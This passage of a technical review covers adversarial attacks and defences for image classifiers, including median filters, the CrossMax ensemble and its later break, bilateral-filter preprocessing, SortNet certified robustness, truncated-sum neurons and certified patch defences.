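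| C&W attack on MNIST | Default settings | Adjusted for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 87.9% | 51% |
| ℓ∞ | 93.6% | 70% |
| ℓ0 | 75.8% | 39% |

By default, a C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works. According to the short note, this is part of why such a simple filter undoes it. Pushing the adversarial examples further across the boundary between two classes removed much of the filter's benefit, even though the attack used no knowledge of the filter.

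A defence that used a median filter also did well in the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, where attackers could not see the defences. It put a 2×2 median in front of four adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions. The entry came fourth of 107 defences, with an average accuracy of 91.2% over all the attacks. Its accuracy was 29.2% against the attack that was most effective against it.

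The entrant's own tests, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, give a better idea of what the filter contributed. The figures are the error rates of the four networks together.

| Networks used to build the attack | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The four defended networks | 100% | 39.4% |
| The four defended networks and five ordinary ones | 99.4% | 43.1% |

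The filter helped only when the attacker had used the gradients of the defended networks. Against attacks built on other networks, it slightly increased the number of errors. If the filter were cleaning adversarial noise out of images, it should have helped against every attack. It may instead disturb perturbations tuned very precisely to one set of weights, which would fit these results. The entrant also doubted that the filter was cleaning the images, and noted that smoothed perturbations from rival teams could fool filters of this kind on 50% to 60% of images.

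### Putting the filter inside the attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Their attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y).

The first term is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. J is a penalty that falls as the network F moves away from the correct answer y, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers adapted the attack only by making the median filter part of F, so that the optimiser differentiated through it. TensorFlow had no median filter at the time, so they wrote one.

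The attack succeeded on every image they tried, about 100 from each dataset. The table shows the average ℓ2 length it needed on MNIST:

| Median window | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.38 |
| 2×2 | 1.57 |
| 3×3 | 1.29 |
| 1×5 | 0.931 |
| 5×5 | 0.612 |

The 3×3 filter, which had given Xu and colleagues their best results against sparse attacks on MNIST, did not make the attacker's task harder. The 2×2 filter raised the perturbation length needed for a successful attack by 14% on MNIST, but lowered it from 0.214 to 0.205 on CIFAR-10. With a 5×5 filter, an attacker needed less than half the perturbation required without one. A window that wide probably erases so much of a thin pen stroke that the network is close to misclassifying the digit before any attack. A 5×5 median can also multiply the Euclidean length of a perturbation by up to five.

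In the same experiment, another filter, which rounds every pixel to black or white, did hinder the attack, raising the average perturbation length on MNIST from 1.38 to 3.86. Some of that increase may reflect a less efficient attack, because rounding has no useful gradient. A median filter does have a gradient almost everywhere.

He et al. minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, so their result does not test the median's guarantee against sparse changes. A fair test would need an ℓ0 attack that differentiates through the filter and can cluster its changes.

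Xu and colleagues recommended the filter as part of a detector, never as a defence by itself. The detector compares the network's predictions on the original image and on filtered copies, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Warren He and colleagues defeated an early version on every image. Xu and colleagues then repeated the attack on MNIST with a detection threshold about 100 times stricter. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted, and on 24% when it had to produce the class the network had rated least likely.

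They also clipped the finished perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and success fell to 1% or less. Clipping is a poor test because the attack had searched for a small ℓ2 length, and its successful examples changed some pixels by 0.79 or more on average. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start. The MNIST detector also used the black-and-white filter, so its resistance is weak evidence about the median.

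### CrossMax, a median over predictions

A median can also combine the answers of several classifiers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attaches the classifiers to different layers of one ResNet-152. Attacks aimed at the last layer had left most earlier layers unaffected, so combining the layers robustly might recover the correct answer. The network also receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

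The combining step, CrossMax, starts from a table of scores with a row for each classifier and a column for each class.

1. Subtract each row's highest score from that row, so that every classifier gives its favourite class a 0.
2. Subtract each column's highest remaining score from that column.
3. For each class, output the median of its column. For layers of a single network, which differ in quality, output the third-highest value instead.

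Here is an example with three classifiers, where an attack has fooled the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Third classifier | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 8.7 | −0.3 |
| Median | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| CrossMax with a median | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With the mean, one very confident classifier turns the cat into a dog. The median and CrossMax both keep the correct answer.

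This protection fails if the attacker can fool most of the classifiers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked each combination as a whole. At 8/255, accuracy fell to about 0% with the plain median, just as it did with the mean. CrossMax kept some accuracy even at 10/255. At 4/255, they also tested its parts separately:

| Steps before the median | Accuracy at 4/255 |
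|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Step 1 only | 4% |
| Step 2 only | 0% |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 22% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0% |

All five versions end with the same median, so the median cannot be what raised accuracy to 22%. The two subtractions did that, and some algebra shows how they can mislead an attack. Suppose every classifier still ranks the true class first. Call the score of some wrong class minus the score of the true class the margin, which is then negative for every classifier. After both subtractions, the true class has an output of 0, and the wrong class has an output of

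(k-th highest margin) − (highest margin),

where k is the rank that step 3 selects. If the margins are −2, −3 and −4, the median version outputs −3 − (−2) = −1. Now let a perturbation raise all three margins by one, to −1, −2 and −3. Every classifier is closer to making a mistake, but the output is still −1.

The gradient helps the attacker even less. To raise the output, an attack can increase the k-th margin or reduce the highest one, and the gradient gives both equal weight. It therefore pushes the classifier nearest to a mistake back towards the right answer until at least one classifier changes its prediction. A mean avoids this problem because raising any margin helps the attacker.

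### Breaking CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks without adversarial training and reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also judged that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the published code and found severe gradient masking. In one check, they replaced the last layer and trained the replacement so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. An attack that works should then succeed on every image, but the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%.

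They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images after each stage, with all earlier changes kept.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients computed with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
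| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row shows a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of the network that combined its layers with a mean, then tested them on the real network, which uses CrossMax. These perturbations worked much better than ones computed through CrossMax, though many of them should have failed if CrossMax had corrected mistakes that a mean would make.

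The next row deals with the fresh noise that the network adds each time it processes an image. Because of this noise, a single gradient partly reflects one particular draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws, known as expectation over transformation (EoT), cancels much of this effect. In a separate test on 32 images, the attack improved with more draws per gradient, up to about 100.

Removing CrossMax from the gradient lowered the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, out of 50.5 lost between AutoAttack and the final attack. On CIFAR-100, it accounted for 12.4 of the 34.1 points lost. The 5.1 and 2.7 points in the row for averaging understate the role of randomness. Zhang and colleagues think the 500 steps of plain PGD had already helped with the noise, and the last row combines extra draws with two other changes. The split also depends on the order of the stages. A reasonable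 reading is that CrossMax accounts for somewhat more than a third of the false robustness, and randomness for much of the rest.

Plots of the loss around an image also suggest two separate problems for an attack. With the randomness on, the loss surface was covered in spikes. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the random draw, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum that could trap an attack.

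Under a second attack, based on one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, accuracy was 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. When Zhang and colleagues counted an image as correct only if both attacks failed, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. They give no separate score for the network with a mean, so CrossMax may still have a small real advantage over it.

The first version of this evaluation contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so each stage could add another 8/255. Zhang and colleagues put the excess at ten times the limit, while Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, puts it at up to twenty times, or 160/255. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and lowered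 their claims. All the figures above come from the corrected version.

Fort argues that successful attacks that stay within the proper limit on strong networks of this type often make changes that a person would also find meaningful. Zhang and colleagues saw this in some of their examples, such as a cat that came to look like a dog, but not in others. They conclude that recognisable perturbations do not show that a network is robust.

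### Noise combined with a bilateral filter

A more recent defence adds random noise to the image and then smooths it with bilateral filters instead of medians. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* tests each part separately on CIFAR-10, using a small network without adversarial training and a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The first attack is a 10-step version of PGD with automatic step sizes, and the second is a 50-step PGD that averages over the noise.

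| Preprocessing | No attack | 10-step attack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ten bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then ten bilateral filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filters alone do almost nothing. With noise, they add 11.0 points under the first attack and 6.9 under the second. The study's explanation is that noise and filtering stop different kinds of perturbation. A filter pulls perturbed images back towards natural ones, so it stops perturbations except those that succeed very close to the original image. Noise moves the image at random, so it stops perturbations that work only in a narrow region. This argument assumes that the filter is smooth and shrinks every perturbation, neither of which is true of a median filter.

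Averaging each gradient over just two draws roughly halved the accuracy of both networks with noise. Given how many draws Zhang and colleagues needed, an attack using more draws would probably have reduced accuracy further.

The study also adds the combination to wide residual networks (WRNs) that have had adversarial training. These are the AutoAttack scores at 8/255, with an averaged version of AutoAttack in the last column:

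| Network | Without preprocessing | With preprocessing | With preprocessing, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Under the averaged attack, the gains range from 1.6 to 6.5 points. The largest network gained the least, but its comparison is also the least exact because the score without preprocessing comes from another group, which trained on three times as much synthetic data. For the WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, a lighter setting with fewer filters gained only 2.1 points. None of these rows separates the effect of the filters from that of the noise, so the filters' share of the gains is unknown.

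The study includes an adaptive attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and uses only the filters when it computes a perturbation. Under this attack at the standard limit, the two WRN-28 networks kept a gain of at least 5.5 points. At larger limits, the preprocessing had a large advantage under the other attacks but not under TABPDA, so the authors suspect that the bilateral filters mask gradients. They still think much of the gain at the standard limit is real.

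TABPDA may not be strong enough to settle this, because it treats the filtered clean image as the average of the filtered noisy ones. That would be correct for a linear filter but isn't for a bilateral one. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels, while most of the filters give little weight to neighbours that differ by much more than 13, so the noise changes which pixels the filters average.

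The other reason comes from the study's results on ten ImageNet classes, where the limit was about 4/255 and the networks had no adversarial training.

| Preprocessing | 10-step attack | TABPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| Bilateral filters | 27.0% | 30.7% |
| Noise | 38.2% | 39.6% |
| Noise, then bilateral filters | 37.9% | 39.0% |

Accuracy is higher under TABPDA than under the standard attack in every row, including the first, where there is no defence to adapt to. TABPDA takes only ten steps and seems to be a weaker attack in general. On these images, the filters also give no protection beyond what the noise provides.

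The study tested a median filter only against FGSM, without noise, and accuracy fell more gradually than with the bilateral filter as the attack grew stronger. FGSM is a one-step attack, which is so poorly suited to a median's gradient that we can learn very little from this result.

### How to test a network that contains medians

The CrossMax network kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its true accuracy under attack was 11% or less, so a good score on a standard set of attacks is not enough to show that a defence is robust. Zhang and colleagues broke the defence with known techniques, and they argue that anyone who proposes a defence should try all of those techniques before claiming robustness.

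An attacker facing a network with median filters would naturally start with the gradient. They can use the straight-through method from training, which computes the exact median in the forward pass and substitutes a soft median's gradient in the backward pass. They should try several degrees of softness.

Transfer attacks avoid the median's gradient. The attacker replaces the median with another operation in a copy of the network, finds perturbations for that copy, and tests them on the original network. Replacing the median with a mean worked against CrossMax, but a mean may be a poor substitute for a 3×3 median filter, because an attack computed through it would be unlikely to use the fine checkerboards that the median passes intact. Removing the filter from the copy would keep these patterns available. If perturbations from any of these copies work better than those computed through the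 exact median, the attack through the exact median was too weak.

Gradient-free attacks provide an independent check on PGD's results. If one succeeds on images where PGD fails, the gradient is probably unreliable. A failed gradient-free attack is less informative. Attacks limited to a few thousand queries made the point-cloud networks with median pooling look far more robust than they were.

The attack also needs enough steps for accuracy to level off. For median pooling on point clouds, 1,000 steps were too few, and Xie and colleagues' white-box curve for their median network stops at 100 steps. If the network also uses randomness, the attacker must average the gradient at each step over enough random draws that adding more makes no difference.

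The attack itself also needs testing. The check with a retrained last layer creates adversarial examples that a working attack must find. A cruder test raises the ℓ∞ limit to half the full brightness range, which lets the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. Accuracy on ten equally common classes then cannot stay above 10% unless the attack is failing. After a bug in their first version, Zhang and colleagues also saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. Such a program can measure every change from the original image, which would have caught the bug.

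## Can networks built from order statistics be proved robust?

A stronger attack can always show that a robust accuracy measured with weaker ones was too high, as happened to CrossMax. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the network's answer. Some of the best certificates for ℓ∞ limits come from networks built on order statistics, although these networks rely mostly on the largest values and very little on the median.

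### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

When layers run one after another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If every layer has a constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the whole network does too, so a perturbation of size ε moves each final score by at most ε.

Suppose such a network scores a photograph 0.50 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and less for everything else, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can lower the cat's score and raise the dog's by at most ε each. The gap between them is 0.08, so no perturbation smaller than 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, can change the answer. In general, the guaranteed radius is half the gap between the top two scores, divided by the network's Lipschitz constant.

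At a limit of 8/255, the gap must therefore exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a large enough radius. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under PGD.

### Why weighted sums fall short

The obvious way to build such a network is to keep ordinary layers but limit the sum of each neuron's absolute weights to 1. Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that these "standard Lipschitz networks" are bad at tasks as simple as a majority vote.

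A simple example is an image of nine pixels, each 0 or 1, labelled "white" if at least five are 1. Two images with different labels can differ in a single pixel, and setting that pixel to 0.5 in both makes them identical, so no classifier can guarantee a radius above 0.5 for both. The median is 1 for every white image and 0 for every other, so a network that outputs the median and one minus the median has a gap of 1 between its scores and a guaranteed radius of half that, 0.5. If the network uses the mean instead, the closest cases have means of 5/9 and 4/9, so the gap falls to 1/9 and the radius to 1/18.

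No standard Lipschitz network, however deep or wide, can guarantee more than 1/18 on all these images. This limit follows from comparing pairs of images that differ in one pixel, where one image has five white pixels and the other has four. There are 630 such pairs, and each pixel is the one that differs in 70 of them. If the absolute values of a first-layer neuron's weights sum to at most 1, its output can change by at most 70 in total over all the pairs. Each neuron in the next layer then has inputs with the same limit, so its output has that limit too, and this continues up to the final scores. The scores can therefore change by an average of only 1/9 per pair, while the median changes by 1 in every pair because it depends on different pixels in different images.

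For d pixels, the limit is 1/(2d), and it holds for every rule that depends only on the number of white pixels, unless the rule gives all images the same label. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a standard Lipschitz network cannot approximate any order statistic well. For the median of nine values between 0 and 1, its worst-case error is at least 4/9, close to the 1/2 of a network that always outputs 0.5.

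The median depends on only one value at a time. This is a drawback in training but an advantage here, because the output responds fully to the pixel that determines it.

### SortNet

Two earlier designs avoid this limit by using order statistics. GroupSort networks sort neurons' outputs within groups, usually pairs, and those that use pairs are called MaxMin networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate an order statistic of d values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which would require at least 13 layers, while earlier studies had used no more than four.

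The other design, the ℓ∞-distance network, has neurons that compute max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b. Two layers of these can represent any order statistic, because any order statistic can be written as a maximum of minima. The median of three values, for example, is max(min(a, b), min(a, c), min(b, c)). Written this way, though, a median of nine needs 126 minima, one for each group of five values.

SortNet, the design that Zhang and colleagues proposed, includes both. Each neuron adds a learned offset to every input, applies a simple function such as the absolute value, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. Its output is

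y = Σ wᵢ s₍ᵢ₎, with Σ |wᵢ| ≤ 1,

where s₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest result. This is the weighted sum that FSPool uses on point clouds, with an added limit on the weights that keeps the neuron's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights at wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, each neuron sets each value to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of what remains. The i-th largest value is that maximum when it is kept and all the larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). For non-negative values, the average of this maximum therefore equals the weighted sum. With ρ = 0.5 and the values 8, 4 and 2, both are 5.25. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took about 14 seconds,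 compared with 19 to 87 seconds for competing methods that propagate bounds through ordinary networks.

These weights favour the largest values. With ρ = 0.5, the median of nine values gets only 3% of the weight, and in SortNet's layers of 5,120 neurons the median gets almost none unless ρ is very close to 1. SortNet is also fully connected rather than convolutional, so its results are only indirect evidence about median filters in image networks.

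### Certified accuracy

The main alternative is to train an ordinary ReLU network and calculate how far its scores can move. Interval bound propagation does this by computing lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. The intervals soon become much wider than the true ranges, so recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training and then check each image with a slower, more exact search.

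De Palma (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026) and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. De Palma allowed the final search up to 600 seconds per image, while SortNet certifies the whole CIFAR-10 test set in eight seconds.

The next table compares SortNet's best certified results with those of the ReLU networks. The ReLU figures come from Melis and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from De Palma.

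| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | SortNet: clean | SortNet: PGD | SortNet: certified | ReLU: clean | ReLU: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% | 98.21% | 98.14% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
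| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

SortNet's certificates are tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its true robust accuracy must lie between 40.39% and 41.50%. This is the only setting in the table where SortNet still leads, by 4.6 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits in this setting. On TinyImageNet, SortNet is ten points behind, possibly because the ReLU networks are convolutional, which suits images better.

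More training data helps SortNet. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to ten million generated images to its training set and reached a certified accuracy of 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

It is less clear how much SortNet gains from order statistics other than the maximum. The best ℓ∞-distance network, which uses only the maximum, had already reached 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.3 points less than SortNet. At 2/255 the difference was 2.8 points. Altstidl and colleagues got their 41.78% after removing dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training. If that dropout was SortNet's own random mask, as seems likely, their best network used only the maximum.

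Networks that can be proved robust are much less accurate. The leading adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 score above 70% under AutoAttack, but nobody can certify such networks in a reasonable time. When Melis and colleagues tried to verify their own adversarially trained networks, they could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Certificates for ℓ2-bounded perturbations have scaled better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certified networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. These networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length. A median filter would weaken this kind of certificate, because a 3×3 median can triple the Euclidean length of a perturbation.

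### A median filter in an ordinary ResNet

Adding median filters to an ordinary ResNet does not give it a useful robustness certificate. Networks built from standard layers other than attention have a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but the bound is usually too large to be useful. Because of its skip connection, a residual block could have a constant of 2 even if its convolutions had a combined constant of 1. A ResNet-152 has 50 such blocks, so the bound would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the guaranteed radius would be half the gap between the top two scores, divided by that number. A median filter has a constant of 1, so it leaves the bound unchanged, but the skip connection and 1×1 convolution in a denoising block increase it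 further.

A median filter could still be part of a network designed for certification. Interval bounds on its output are easy to compute because the median is monotone. The lowest possible output is the median of the nine lower bounds, and the highest is the median of the nine upper bounds, so the filter adds no looseness of its own. None of the certified networks in the table contains a median filter, so we don't know whether adding one would improve their accuracy.

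### Dropping the largest and smallest products

The median's resistance to outliers should matter most when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, applied a milder version of this idea to the first layer of a network, where each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest.

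The earlier median neuron had the products 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, it drops 1 and 5 and outputs the sum of the rest, 9. If an attacker raises the first product to 50, the neuron drops 50 and 2 and outputs 12. Raising it to 5,000 gives 12 again. In general, if an attacker changes at most k of d products, the output cannot exceed the sum of the d − 2k largest clean products or fall below the sum of the d − 2k smallest.

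With k = 2, only the median of the five products would remain. But Beliaev and colleagues used k = 10 on MNIST, where each first-layer neuron has 784 products and so kept 97% of them. This probably explains why accuracy on clean images hardly changed, whereas replacing whole sums with medians badly damaged deep networks.

The bound applies to one neuron and does not certify the network's answer. Beliaev and colleagues proved a broader result for an idealised problem in which two classes follow Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates. As the number of coordinates grows, a single truncated neuron with the best weights tolerates as many changed coordinates as any classifier could, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of the number of coordinates. The proof does not extend to deep networks or photographs.

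Truncation also makes the theory of learning harder. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that two inputs can each have a positive truncated sum while their total has a negative one. For example, with three products and k = 1, the lists (5, 1, −10) and (−10, 1, 5) both give 1, but their total, (−5, 2, −5), gives −5. Standard arguments about how well a classifier generalises from its training data rely on this never happening.

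For real images, the evidence comes from attacks. Beliaev and colleagues trained networks adversarially with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, then tested them with the same attack and a larger number of queries. These are the results with 5,000 queries per image:

| Network | Clean | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.02% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.73% | 92.97% | 58.79% |
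| CIFAR-10, ordinary VGG | 87.68% | 39.65% | 26.36% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated VGG | 87.27% | 67.77% | 53.13% |

Truncation lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Adversarial training lowers it by more. The same networks scored about 99.3% and 91% without adversarial training.

However, the true robust accuracies are probably lower. For the truncated MNIST network with eight changed pixels, accuracy fell from 85.94% at 300 queries to 73.24% at 1,000 and 58.79% at 5,000, with no sign of levelling off.

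The attacker could also set pixels to values 100 times beyond the normal range, which makes an ordinary sum look especially fragile. On MNIST with this extended range, a second attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, typically needed one pixel to fool the ordinary network and 17 to fool the truncated one. With normal pixel values, the gap narrowed to 13 and 21. On CIFAR-10, the truncated network kept a large advantage even with normal values, with 17 pixels needed to fool it and 3 to fool the ordinary network.

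### Combining local predictions against patches

In the patch defence by Xiang and colleagues described earlier, a patch can corrupt at most k of the local predictions, where k is known. The robustness guarantee then depends on how the network combines these predictions.

One earlier defence clips every local score to between −1 and 1. At each corrupted position, an attacker can therefore add at most 1 to a wrong class and take at most 1 from the right one. A patch that corrupts k positions cannot change the prediction if, for every possible patch location, the right class leads by more than 2k over the positions outside the patch.

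Another patch defence takes a majority vote. Each corrupted vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so the leader must again be ahead by more than 2k votes. If a patch can reach 36 of 676 positions, for example, the lead must exceed 72 votes. With two classes, a majority vote equals the median of votes recorded as 0 or 1, so this defence is the closest of these patch defences to a median.

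Xiang and colleagues add up the positive evidence for each class and remove the window with the most evidence. After this removal, a patch cannot leave a wrong class with more evidence than that class had outside the patch. If the removed window covers the patch, the evidence the patch added is gone. If it is a different window, it held at least as much evidence as the patch, so removing it takes away at least as much as the patch added.

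The patch and the mask can each remove evidence for the correct class. Suppose that class has 100 units of evidence in total and at most 10 in any window. At least 80 units must remain, so the answer is safe if no wrong class has 80 or more outside the patch.

The table compares these methods for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 ones. The band networks classify narrow strips of the image separately.

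| Method | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: certified | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| Masking, BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| Majority vote, bands | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| Masking, bands | 43.6% | 15.7% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

With bands, masking certifies only about 1.6 points more than the majority vote. Its much larger lead over clipping may come from the masking or from the training, because Xiang and colleagues also trained their BagNet specifically for certification.

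Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from restricting how much of the image each prediction uses. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet, an undefended BagNet scored 56.5%, and masking lowered the BagNet's score only to 54.6%.

Xiang and colleagues suggest the median and the truncated mean as other ways to combine local predictions, but did not test them. With 36 of 676 positions corrupted, the median score for each class would stay between roughly the 45th and 55th percentiles of its clean scores. But an object that affects fewer than half the positions might hardly change the median for its class, so clean accuracy could fall sharply on photographs of small objects.
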